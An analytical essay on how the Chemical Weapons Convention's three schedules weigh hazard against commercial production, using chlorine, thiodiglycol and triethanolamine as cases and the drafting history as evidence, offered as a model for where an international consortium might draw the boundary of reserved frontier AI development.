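# Weighing hazard against commercial use: the Chemical Weapons Convention's scheduling criteria and the boundary of frontier AI

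## The Convention's three schedules and the AI boundary problem

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a 1993 treaty, in force since 1997, that bans chemical weapons and puts parts of the chemical industry under international monitoring. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 193 states bound by the treaty as of December 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. In 2023 it completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, and its main task since then has been to keep new chemical weapons from appearing.

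That task is harder to define than destroying old shells. Many chemicals that someone could make into a weapon are also used in inks, medicines and plastics, and no government would close those industries to remove the risk. The treaty's negotiators wrote a rule about purpose so that they could forbid the weapons without forbidding the chemicals. They also drew up three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals inspectors should watch.

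Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar sorting problem. Some proposals would reserve the most dangerous AI development for a single international body, so someone would have to decide which development is dangerous enough to qualify.

### What the Convention bans

Under Article I, each State Party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else do any of this. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty explains that the phrase bars a state from using chemical weapons even in reply to a chemical attack, in a civil war or against terrorists at home. The older ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, covered only use in international war. States must also destroy the chemical weapons they own and, with rare exceptions,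 the plants that made them.

Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines a chemical weapon in three parts. The first is toxic chemicals and their precursors, the second is munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing those chemicals, and the third is equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. Any one of these counts as a chemical weapon by itself, so an empty canister designed to spread nerve agent is one. The U.S. government reads "directly" in the third part as "solely", so an ordinary artillery piece is not a chemical weapon, even though it could fire a chemical shell.

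A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The quoted phrase excludes explosives, which injure by blast. The definition covers chemicals of any origin, so ricin, a poison from castor beans, meets it just as a synthetic nerve agent does. A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part, at any stage and by whatever method, in producing a toxic chemical. Taken alone, these two definitions would cover many ordinary chemicals, since the reactants used at early stages include common raw materials.

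What keeps them within bounds is the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. "Permitted purpose" is short for the treaty's own phrase, "purposes not prohibited under this Convention". There are four groups of them:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends;
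- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels and lubricants;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a 2018 blog post about chlorine attacks in Syria, points out that prohibition is the default. A chemical counts as a weapon unless it has a permitted purpose.

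Under the condition about types and quantities, a holder cannot justify having a chemical just by naming a permitted purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this condition the "Principle of Consistency". Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, for instance, but the U.S. government notes that police could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, because the type of chemical does not suit the task. Similarly, a laboratory that tests gas masks has a reason to hold a little nerve agent, but not a warehouse of it.

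### Chlorine as a test of the rule

The Trench reported in 2018 that industry produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year. Chlorine is also a choking agent. Breathing in enough of it causes fluid to build up in the air sacs of the lungs, in effect drowning the person.

Suppose a water company buys chlorine to disinfect a town's supply. Chlorine can kill through its action on the body, so it is a toxic chemical and, by default, a chemical weapon. The company's chlorine falls outside the definition because its purpose is peaceful and the amount in the tanks matches what the waterworks needs. If somebody sets aside one cylinder from the same delivery to drop on a village, that cylinder immediately becomes a chemical weapon, because none of the four permitted purposes covers the plan. This is true even before any gas is released, since the definition depends on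 what the holder intends.

On 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, an attack that EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, treats as the beginning of modern chemical warfare. After an attack on Kafr Zeita in Syria on 1 October 2016, open sources reported two chlorine cylinders near a field hospital. OPCW (2022) announced that its Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that an industrial chlorine cylinder was used as a weapon there.

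A second OPCW team, whose job is to identify those responsible, issued its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), on Kafr Zeita, in January 2026. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinder, according to *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

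Chlorine is on none of the three schedules. Its use at Kafr Zeita was a use of chemical weapons all the same.

### What the schedules are for

The schedules form part B of the treaty's Annex on Chemicals and identify the chemicals to which the treaty's verification measures apply. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

For verification, governments collect information about scheduled chemicals from the firms that handle them and declare it to the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit plants to check whether the declarations are complete and accurate. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these routine visits as cooperative rather than investigative. States must also report imports and exports of scheduled chemicals. A chemical's schedule determines how much of it a plant may handle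 before these duties begin.

A list suits this work in a way the general purpose criterion could not, because a plant manager can look up whether a product is on a schedule but cannot reasonably report everything that someone might misuse. Inspectors can also compare the tonnes in a tank with the tonnes reported on a form far more easily than they can establish what a company intends.

The ban and the schedules have separate functions, so a chemical's place on a schedule does not settle whether a given batch of it is a weapon. Chlorine is unscheduled but can be used as a weapon, while a state may lawfully make small amounts of even the most restricted chemicals in a single small-scale facility to develop protection against chemical weapons or for medical research. Each State Party must ensure that all toxic chemicals under its jurisdiction or control, scheduled or not, serve only permitted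 purposes, and must make violations a crime for individuals and companies. Any State Party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another State Party, declared or not.

It makes sense for the ban to be wider than the lists, because drafters can list only chemicals they know about or can at least describe. The U.S. government says the broad definition aims to ban "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that permitted purposes cannot justify. If the treaty had defined chemical weapons by its schedules, a chemist could have evaded it by inventing a poison that was not on them.

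In practice, the schedules still draw attention away from the general purpose criterion. The U.S. government expected most States Parties to look to the schedules when deciding which agents and precursors count as chemical weapons. The Trench reports that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the criterion, and that this affects its position on chlorine. This is one blog's reading, but the legal text offers little support for the view it attributes to Russia.

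The Trench gives two reasons why the negotiators left chlorine off the schedules. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, nobody at the talks believed that anyone would again choose chlorine as a weapon, and the volume in trade would have made any inspection system unworkable. The use of chlorine in Syria has since proved that belief wrong. The second reason, which is unrelated to how dangerous the gas is, still holds.

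### The three schedules

Schedule 1 holds the chemicals that pose the greatest risk to the Convention and have little or no lawful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk, many of them important precursors. Industry uses these chemicals but does not make them in large commercial quantities. PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* describes one of them, thiodiglycol, as an ingredient of pen ink that can also be a precursor to mustard agents. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may produce on a large scale for lawful purposes. One example is phosgene, a choking agent of the First World War that manufacturers now use in many commercial products.

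Each schedule has one part for toxic chemicals and another for precursors. Some entries are single compounds and others are families. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition for readers without a chemistry degree, shows sarin as one example of a family defined by a general formula. The entry therefore covers sarin's close chemical relatives, including any that nobody has yet made.

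Under the guidelines in Part A of the Annex, a chemical's schedule depends on more than its toxicity. The other considerations are whether anyone has used it as a weapon, how close it is to a weapon as a precursor, and how much of it industry makes for lawful purposes. Unlike the other three, the last criterion concerns the chemical's place in the economy, which a chemist could not determine from the molecule.

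### The boundary problem in AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. At the United Kingdom's 2023 AI Safety Summit, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged that such models pose risks, both from deliberate misuse and from unintended departures from what people want of them. They also agreed that many of these risks are international.

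Scholars have made a range of suggestions for what states should do about it together, but the question remains open. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe two common proposals in *Governing dual-use technologies*. In the first, a joint project focused on safety carries out certain kinds of advanced AI development. In the second, international institutions set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised development or certify national regulators. The exclusive version of the first proposal is an international AI consortium, a joint body of states that alone may develop AI beyond an agreed boundary. Development beyond that boundary is the reserved frontier, and all other development stays open to companies, universities and individual governments.

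Such a consortium cannot begin work until its members agree where to draw the boundary. The obvious basis is dangerous capability, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as aiding weapons development or carrying out cyberattacks. But the members cannot reserve the dangerous models and leave the useful ones alone, because a general-purpose model can be both. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them, and the company sells the same product to both.

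Models near the boundary may therefore be both dangerous and commercially important. A low boundary would restrict development that businesses already depend on, which would give the states where those businesses operate a reason to stay out of the agreement. A high boundary would avoid this but could leave the capabilities that prompted the agreement unrestricted.

Wasil and colleagues looked to older treaties for lessons, comparing five arrangements for dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses), including the OPCW. They examined each one's purpose, core powers, governance and record of non-compliance, but had no separate heading for how an agreement sorts the things it governs. A consortium would need to settle how to do this before it could use any of its powers. The Convention's guidelines are a written attempt to do it for substances that can be both hazardous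 and valuable.

The comparison is between methods of classification and does not assume that AI models are weapons. The Convention does not treat every dangerous chemical as a weapon; the water company's chlorine is one example. The treaty also offers no precedent for the consortium itself, since it forbids chemical weapons to every State Party and gives no group of states an exclusive right to make them.

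The schedules are the part of the Convention most relevant to the AI boundary. The general purpose criterion works because inspectors can usually compare an owner's purpose for a batch of chlorine with the quantity in the tank. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and a boundary on development has to apply before anyone has used the model. The consortium's boundary would therefore have to work more like a schedule, sorting models by what they are and can do.

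## How the guidelines measure hazard

The treaty's negotiators sorted chemicals by risk. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks written for a United Nations research institute, explains that risk combined how toxic a chemical is with what it could be used for. The approach owes much to a 1985 Swedish proposal to divide chemicals into three groups according to how far states had used them as weapons or might do so.

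The finished guidelines divide this idea into separate tests. The table below lists the hazard tests from the OPCW's text of the Annex and omits each schedule's criterion on commercial use. Part A of each schedule lists toxic chemicals, and part B lists precursors.

| Test | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the Convention | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "risk" |
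| Weapon history | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon | No test | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon |
| Toxicity and "other properties" | These "would enable" its use as a weapon | These "could enable" its use as a weapon | These "might enable" its use as a weapon |
| Structure | Closely related to a toxic chemical on Schedule 1, with comparable properties known or expected | No test | No test |
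| Role as a precursor | Can serve in the "final single technological stage" of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Can serve in a reaction at the final stage of forming a chemical on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part A, or is important in producing one | Is important in producing a chemical on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part B |

### A scale made of words

The toxicity test is worded almost identically in all three schedules. The only changes, from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, are in the level of risk ("high", "significant", then no adjective) and the verb ("would", "could", then "might"). These words seem to grade how confident a government should be that a chemical would work as a weapon, rather than how many people it would kill. The Annex neither defines them nor gives chemists a way to tell "could" from "might", so two governments could read the same laboratory data and favour different schedules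 in good faith.

All three guidelines state that the criteria "shall be taken into account", which obliges governments to consider them but does not specify how many a chemical must meet. The Schedule 1 guideline is more definite about what makes a chemical high risk. Its structure, its toxicity and other properties, or its role as a precursor can each be enough on its own.

### Weapon history

The guidelines for Schedules 1 and 3 list a chemical's record as a weapon first, then whether it "poses otherwise" a risk. "Otherwise" implies that such a record is enough to show the risk, without an argument from the chemical's properties. This is sensible because a state that filled shells with a chemical had presumably tested that it worked.

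The negotiators widened this test. In the August 1989 draft, which Bernauer reprints, only past stockpiling counted. The final text adds production and use to the tests for Schedules 1 and 3, and development to the test for Schedule 1 only. A chemical that a military laboratory developed as a weapon but never produced would therefore meet the history test for Schedule 1 but not for Schedule 3.

Military history is not a criterion for Schedule 2, but a chemical with a military past can still belong there because of its properties. BZ, a drug-like agent that the United States once stockpiled, was on Schedule 1 in the 1989 draft and is on Schedule 2 today.

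A chemical's history as a weapon is the easiest test to apply, because it is a matter of historical fact. But the test cannot identify a new agent, and it does not settle which schedule an old one belongs on. Armies used both sulfur mustard and phosgene in the First World War, yet sulfur mustard is on Schedule 1 and phosgene, which has a large civilian market, is on Schedule 3.

### Toxicity and the "other properties"

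For a chemical without a weapon record, the guidelines' test is "lethal or incapacitating toxicity as well as other properties", so toxicity alone is not sufficient. A weapon also has to survive storage and reach its victims in a harmful form, which depends on stability, volatility (how readily a liquid turns to vapour) and ease of dispersal. A very potent poison can be a poor weapon if it breaks down quickly or does harm only by injection.

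The Annex does not list these properties. The 1989 draft was slightly more specific, referring to "physical and chemical properties" that enable use as a weapon. The looser final wording allows for technical change. If somebody learned to stabilise a poison that had decayed too fast to store, governments could reconsider it without first amending the guidelines.

Incapacitating toxicity covers agents meant to disable people rather than kill them. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an illustrated guide for diplomats, classes BZ as a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. The treaty has no formula for separating incapacitating agents from lethal ones. Reaching Critical Will's *Chemical weapons*, a disarmament group's web page, gives a common rule that an agent is incapacitating if less than a hundredth of the lethal dose can disable someone. Almost any poison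 will disable at some dose, so the useful measure is the ratio between the disabling dose and the lethal dose.

### The abandoned toxicity classes

The guidelines contain no numerical limit on toxicity, although the negotiators had numbers for years. The treaty took shape in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, whose committee on chemical weapons published successive drafts. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) divides toxic chemicals into three classes by median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a group of test animals:

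- "super-toxic lethal chemicals", at or below 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, injected under the skin;
- "other lethal chemicals", above 0.5 and up to 10 milligrams per kilogram;
- "other harmful chemicals", which took in the rest.

The draft set parallel limits for inhaled poisons, calculated by multiplying the concentration in the air by the minutes of exposure. Bernauer traces the figures to an earlier joint US-Soviet paper.

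Classifying chemicals by toxicity requires an agreed way of measuring it, and published toxicity figures often came from incompatible methods. In March 1982, 32 experts from 25 countries unanimously recommended a standard test. A laboratory would give 20 rats 0.5 milligrams per kilogram and count the deaths over seven days. If half or more died, the chemical was classified as super-toxic. If fewer died, another 20 rats received 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the result decided between the two lower classes. The test showed only whether a chemical's lethal dose was above or below each threshold, not the dose itself.

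Much in the drafts depended on these classes. Five of the twelve proposed criteria for Schedule 1 applied only to super-toxic lethal chemicals. The Conference on Disarmament was also considering separate rules for plants making super-toxic chemicals that were not on Schedule 1. One version would have covered any plant whose product met the numerical limit and whose output passed a set amount; the figures under discussion were 10, 100 and 1,000 kilograms a year.

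Footnotes to the drafts show that delegates had trouble settling the toxicity limits. They worried about chemicals just outside the top class and discussed covering those within 10 to 20 per cent of the limit, or admitting them as exceptions. Some wanted to add criteria on suitability for weapons, because many super-toxic substances would never be usable as weapons. One proposal would have created an "ultra-toxic" class at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, which Bernauer thought would probably include a number of toxins (poisons that living things produce) and agents not yet developed as weapons. Delegates also disagreed about whether to define the lowest class by lethal dose, since some harmful chemicals normally disable people instead of killing them.

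According to one footnote, the figures might need slight changes after laboratory measurements so that sulfur mustard would fall into the top class. The negotiators already knew that mustard belonged among the most dangerous chemicals and were prepared to move the threshold to put it there, so its class did not depend on the measured figure.

Bernauer reports that the definitions received less attention as the lists filled up, since a named chemical needs no class. By August 1989, part of the draft's Schedule 2 covered dangerous toxic chemicals outside Schedule 1, and its only entry was the nerve agent amiton. Work on the subject continued, however. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists a Canadian study on measuring toxicity, submitted in August 1990, and says that the committee had asked a Dutch delegate, Arend Meerburg, to lead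 consultations on the schedules, guidelines and definitions. The committee also met industry representatives in June 1991 to discuss them. The final treaty has neither the classes nor the limits.

Keeping the numbers would have let a company test a new compound and work out for itself how the treaty would treat it, and would have given governments less room to argue for the result they wanted. But the final text's vagueness mostly affects the governments that decide what to list, not plant managers, who work from the finished schedules. That seems reasonable, provided the governments keep the schedules up to date.

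### Structural similarity

Only Schedule 1 has a test based on molecular structure. A chemical can qualify if its structure is closely related to that of a toxic chemical already on Schedule 1 and it "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties". According to the OPCW guide, a molecule's structure determines how it behaves, so chemicals closely related to a nerve agent are likely to be nerve agents too.

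A chemical similar in structure to a toxic one is likely to be toxic too, but this isn't certain, since a small change to a molecule can remove its toxicity. The 1989 drafts listed similar structure as a criterion without mentioning comparable properties, and a footnote recorded the objection that similarity "by itself would not be sufficient". The final test addresses that objection by also requiring comparable properties. It is enough that these "can be expected", so governments can list a chemical before anyone has made and tested it.

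The test gives governments a reason to add chemicals that fall just outside a listed family, where someone trying to evade the lists would probably look first.

Schedules 2 and 3 have no equivalent structural test. The draft of Schedule 3 compared chemicals with known chemical weapons, but by their physical, chemical and toxicological properties rather than their structures, and the final version omitted this comparison. A structural test at that level might have covered a very large number of harmless industrial products.

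### Precursors and distance from a weapon

NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty, sums up the basis of the schedules as toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility. It leaves out the test behind most of the entries, which is whether a chemical is a precursor. Precursors make up 28 of the 47 entries in the OPCW guide (4 of the 16 on Schedule 1, 11 of the 14 on Schedule 2 and 13 of the 17 on Schedule 3).

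A precursor may not be especially poisonous. It is hazardous because of what someone could make from it, and the guidelines measure this by how near it stands to the finished agent. A poster, OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, illustrates the idea with three listed chemicals:

- thionyl chloride, on Schedule 3;
- thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2;
- sulfur mustard, on Schedule 1.

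Each of the first two is a precursor, and thiodiglycol, the pen-ink ingredient, stands closer to the weapon.

Schedule 1 includes precursors that can be used in the "final single technological stage" of producing one of its toxic chemicals. Someone who holds such a precursor has almost finished the work. The guideline applies whether that stage happens "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere". The mention of munitions addresses an old dispute over binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form the agent while the shell or bomb is on its way to the target. The United States had a programme to build them. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the treaty to name binary weapons explicitly, while the United States replied that the general definition of a chemical weapon already covered them. The treaty reflects both positions. Its definitions, in the English text published by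 METI, Japan's economy ministry, include a "key component" of binary systems, which is the precursor that matters most to the toxicity of the final product and reacts rapidly with the others. The Schedule 1 guideline needs no special category for binary weapons because it already covers a final stage that happens inside a shell.

A precursor can qualify for Schedule 2 by taking part in a reaction at the final stage of forming a chemical on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part A, or by posing a significant risk because of its importance in producing such a chemical. Importance is a matter of judgement, not a count of production steps. One view recorded in Bernauer's reprinted draft is that the risk depends on how much the precursor contributes to the structure of the final chemical, or on its role in making that chemical toxic. A reactant that many other substances could replace would presumably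 matter less, even if it were used late in the process.

Schedule 3 covers chemicals important in producing something on Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part B. Since part B consists of precursors, Schedule 3 includes precursors of precursors. The negotiators also considered a firmer rule for this schedule. Under a bracketed proposal in the 1989 draft, a Schedule 3 precursor would have had to contribute at least one atom other than hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen or oxygen to the end product. This would have excluded many common organic compounds, but doubts about whether it was too restrictive were already recorded in a footnote. The rule was too restrictive, because it would have excluded three chemicals that contain only those four elements, including triethanolamine, which were suggested for Schedule 3 in the same draft and are on it now.

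A summary chart in the OPCW guide ranks the schedules by the number of reaction steps to a chemical weapon, with Schedule 1 the closest and Schedule 3 the furthest. This fairly describes the general pattern, but the guidelines set no minimum number of steps for Schedule 3. A chemical that is important for directly making a Schedule 1 agent could meet the precursor test for either Schedule 2 or Schedule 3, because the hazard wording of the two tests differs only in the word "significant".

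The guidelines measure a precursor's distance only to chemicals already on the schedules, not to every poison that someone might turn into a weapon. A precursor to an unlisted agent can therefore fail every precursor test, however close it is to that agent. Once governments list the agent, its precursors become candidates for listing too, but they are not added automatically.

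## How the guidelines count commercial production

Each guideline ends with a criterion about a chemical's lawful market. All three criteria refer to purposes "not prohibited under this Convention", so production for weapons never counts. The wording in the OPCW's text of the Annex shows that the criteria measure different things.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | It has "little or no use" | It is "not produced in large commercial quantities" | It "may be produced in large commercial quantities" |
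| What it measures | How much lawful use the chemical has | How much industry actually makes | Whether industry might make a lot |
| What counts against listing | More than a little lawful use | Large-scale lawful production | Nothing |

### Use, production and value

The Schedule 1 criterion says "little or no use" rather than "no use", presumably because even a nerve agent has some lawful use, such as testing gas masks. In *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000), Kenyon takes "little" to mean quantity. He describes Schedule 1 chemicals as having no known peaceful uses, or such uses only in very small quantities.

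On that reading, a chemical can be valuable and still have "little" use. Bernauer reports, for example, that nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 blister agent, also had medical uses, including cancer treatment. A drug may matter a great deal to patients, but doctors give it in small doses, so the total quantity stays low.

None of the criteria includes price, jobs or whether a substitute exists. A cheap detergent ingredient that factories make by the thousand tonnes therefore has a stronger case for a schedule with lighter controls than an expensive medicine made by the kilogram.

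The word "commercial" in the other two criteria presumably excludes laboratory batches, but does not settle how to treat captive use, in which a company makes a chemical and uses all of it in its own processes. The Conference on Disarmament lists captive use among the subjects negotiators discussed with industry representatives in June 1991, but the final guidelines do not mention it.

If industry currently makes a chemical in large quantities, that counts against putting it on Schedule 2. The "may be" in the Schedule 3 criterion is looser. It could mean that large-scale production is possible, or that it is no obstacle to listing. Under either reading, governments can put a chemical with a small market on Schedule 3.

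The criteria also overlap. A chemical that nobody uses for any lawful purpose meets the first two, and the third does not exclude it. A small market is therefore not enough to put a chemical on a stricter schedule, which only the hazard tests can do, though a large market can be a reason to keep it off one.

### No number for "large"

The Annex does not specify how many tonnes make a quantity "large", and no later OPCW decision seems to have set a figure. The Annex also does not specify whether to count one country's output or the world's, or over what period.

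In the August 1989 draft that Bernauer reprints, a footnote to the Schedule 3 criterion said that a quantitative test, "possibly including a numerical threshold", needed further discussion. A footnote to the Schedule 2 criterion tied the question to what routine inspections and on-site instruments could achieve, and to the need for efficient verification. The negotiators finished the treaty three years later without agreeing on a number.

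Two figures elsewhere in the treaty could be mistaken for definitions of a large or small market. One is the 30 tonnes a year above which a plant must declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical, but this threshold applies to a single plant, and only to chemicals already on the list.

The other figure is in the definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which helps determine which plants states must destroy. The definition covers plants for Schedule 1 chemicals and for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has almost no lawful use. The Conference on Disarmament's draft of February 1989 left blank the number of kilograms of lawful use a year that would take a chemical outside this definition. Article II of the finished treaty sets it at one tonne a year within a State Party. The negotiators could evidently agree on a number for lawful use, but they did not apply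 it to the "little or no use" criterion for Schedule 1.

Setting a number for "large" would make the guidelines more predictable, but a chemical close to the limit might qualify for a different schedule every few years as demand for it changed. Producers would also have a reason to exceed the limit, since higher output points towards a lighter schedule.

Governments would also need reliable production figures. Firms do not have to declare their output of a chemical until it is on a schedule, but governments need the figure earlier, when they are deciding whether to list it. Even the declared figures are imprecise. Kenyon explains that plants handling chemicals outside Schedule 1 report their output only in wide ranges, to protect commercial secrets.

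### The criterion in the rolling text

The negotiators worked from a draft called the rolling text, first introduced at the end of 1983, and put wording they had not agreed in square brackets. Several parts of the draft mentioned lawful use, including the guidelines for Schedule 1, which referred to chemicals with "little or no use except as chemical weapons". The final version refers to permitted purposes instead, which makes clear that research on protection counts as a use.

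The Conference on Disarmament's February 1989 text also had a category of "key precursors", which posed a significant risk because of their importance in making a toxic chemical. One bracketed characteristic was that a key precursor had no permitted use, or was used only in "minimal quantities". According to a footnote, the placement of this wording depended on how the treaty would deal with chemicals such as isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent that is on none of the schedules today.

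Bernauer describes the draft Schedule 3 as the least risky category, covering dual-purpose chemicals and precursors that industry produced and consumed in large quantities. Under the August 1989 guidelines, a dual-purpose chemical had to be "produced in large commercial quantities". States also had to have stockpiled it as a weapon, or its properties had to be similar to those of known weapons. Precursors had to meet the same production requirement.

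The final text replaced "is" with "may be" and made production one of several considerations. A toxic chemical with a history of military use but only a small market would have failed the draft test for Schedule 3, but it can meet the final one.

The final Schedule 2 criterion covers both toxic chemicals and precursors. In the August 1989 draft, it was still in brackets and applied only to precursors. For toxic chemicals, the draft recorded only a view that they might have commercial use.

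Bernauer also writes that even a key precursor might have to go on Schedule 3 if industry made enormous amounts of it, because putting it on Schedule 2 would strain the new organisation's resources or interfere too much with peaceful activities. Under the draft, plants making Schedule 2 chemicals would face routine on-site inspections, while those making Schedule 3 chemicals would mainly report data. He concludes that the guidelines could not rest on abstract criteria such as toxicity alone.

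Production volume therefore served mainly as a measure of how much work and disruption inspections would cause, and much less as an estimate of a chemical's value to the economy. It is only a rough measure of the inspection burden, because a single site making 10,000 tonnes a year might take less effort to inspect than 50 sites making ten tonnes each.

### What industry asked for

The chemical industry became involved late, when the talks sped up and a treaty suddenly looked possible. In October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90 per cent of US chemical manufacturing, announced its support. It urged the US government to press for protection of confidential business information, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants, and said no routine system could be foolproof. Bernauer reports that the European and Japanese associations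 held similar views.

The industry expected the treaty to bring extra work and some risk of losing trade secrets. Its leaders supported the treaty anyway, partly for public relations. According to Kenyon, they felt they needed to be seen to back it and to have no part in producing chemical weapons.

These concerns gave companies a reason to care which schedule their products were on, since a Schedule 2 listing would bring inspectors to the plant. But the demands that Bernauer and Kenyon report are about inspections and secrecy. Neither describes an association asking for the phrase "large commercial quantities" or proposing a tonnage.

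In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for governments and industry, which Kenyon calls the high point of their consultations. The United States had announced it in March as a meeting about trade in precursors and equipment that could be used in weapons programmes. Many non-aligned countries regarded export controls as discriminatory and feared the conference would promote them. The organisers changed its purpose to supporting the treaty talks, and 66 states attended.

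At Canberra the industry's representatives said collectively, for the first time, that they would work with governments towards a global ban. They wanted a treaty that would protect "the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals" and the transfer of technology, which most developing countries wanted too. They also planned a permanent industry forum in Geneva to give the negotiators practical advice.

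Both production criteria were already in the draft of 18 August, a month before the conference, so the conference cannot have been their source. It contributed political support and a regular way for negotiators to consult the companies that made the chemicals. The consultation mattered because, as Bernauer points out, judging where a chemical belonged required detailed knowledge of how much of it industry made and consumed.

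The negotiators' June 1991 meetings with industry dealt more directly with the lists. Less than two months later, on 19 August, the delegate leading the technical consultations circulated a discussion paper on the schedules and guidelines, according to the Conference on Disarmament's records. Industry may well have influenced the final wording, but the dates alone do not prove it.

### Three chemicals compared

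OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) is a brochure that helps governments identify chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3. It names the 49 most traded, based on what states declared from 1997 to 2014. Triethanolamine, thiodiglycol and dimethyl methylphosphonate are among them.

The brochure gives examples of industrial uses but no tonnages, so it cannot show which of the three has a "large" market. Each has its own international customs code, so trade statistics could in principle track it separately, but they would miss anything a country makes and consumes at home.

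#### Triethanolamine

Triethanolamine is common in toiletries and detergents and is also a precursor to nitrogen mustard. The August 1989 suggestion to consider triethanolamine and two related compounds for Schedule 3 followed an observation in Bernauer's reprinted draft that the list had no nitrogen mustard precursors.

Triethanolamine fits the guidelines well. It meets the hazard tests for scheduling, and on hazard alone it could have gone on either Schedule 2 or Schedule 3. Its market explains why it is on Schedule 3. The two related compounds need not have markets of the same size, since the final criterion requires only that large-scale production "may" occur.

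#### Thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol, which is used in ink, is a harder case. Bernauer describes it as a single stage away from mustard agent, which suggests that it could have met the precursor test for Schedule 1. But it has too many lawful uses to meet the "little or no use" criterion.

The reason thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 and not Schedule 3 is less clear. Governments submitted data during the talks showing that industry produced and consumed some Schedule 2 chemicals in considerable quantities, and Bernauer gives thiodiglycol as the example. A footnote in the August 1989 draft recorded a view that it belonged on Schedule 3. SIPRI and a working group of Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with disarmament, apparently considered the question important enough to study how much thiodiglycol the world made and whether inspectors could monitor it.

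Kenyon says that Schedule 2 chemicals have "relatively limited" lawful use, but he describes one of them, thiodiglycol, as "widely used" in printing inks. Both can be true if many printers each need only a little. The negotiators may have judged that the total was not "large", or they may have accepted that it was and decided that thiodiglycol's closeness to mustard mattered more. The guidelines allow either judgment, since they only require governments to take the criteria into account.

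#### Dimethyl methylphosphonate

Dimethyl methylphosphonate, an ingredient of flame retardants, is on Schedule 2 as part of a family. The entry covers chemicals not already on Schedule 1 in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms. Negotiators could therefore include dimethyl methylphosphonate because of the family's hazard, without deciding whether the chemical itself had a large market.

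This family has substantial industrial use and accounts for 22 of the 32 Schedule 2 products in the OPCW brochure. Many are flame retardants for polyurethane foams, polyester fabrics, curtains, buildings or cars, and one is a polymer made from dimethyl methylphosphonate. Another member of the family is an ingredient of fire retardants for aircraft.

The Schedule 2 criterion is difficult to apply to an entry that covers a family of chemicals. It depends on whether a chemical is made in large commercial quantities, but a family can include both widely sold products and compounds that nobody has ever made. If negotiators consider only the typical member, they may miss a commercially important one. If they add up the output of every member, one popular product could move the whole family, including its more hazardous members, to a less strict schedule.

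### Exemptions within families

One way around this problem is to keep a family of chemicals on Schedule 2 but exempt particular members by name, which the Annex allows. Where an entry covers all combinations of certain alkyl groups (small chains of carbon and hydrogen), each resulting chemical is on the schedule unless the text explicitly exempts it.

The clearest evidence of a commercial motive concerns a family of amino alcohols on Schedule 2. The treaty exempts two members, N,N-dimethylaminoethanol and N,N-diethylaminoethanol, along with certain of their salts. A footnote in the August 1989 draft, reprinted by Bernauer, suggested restricting the family to its diisopropyl members "in view of the scale of the commercial production" of the others, which could then go on Schedule 3. Another view was that governments should reconsider where the whole family belonged if it was not suitably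 restricted.

The footnote mentions the commercial production of a group of chemicals. That group includes the two that the treaty later exempted, though the footnote does not name them. It is reasonable to conclude that the treaty exempted them at least partly because they had commercial markets.

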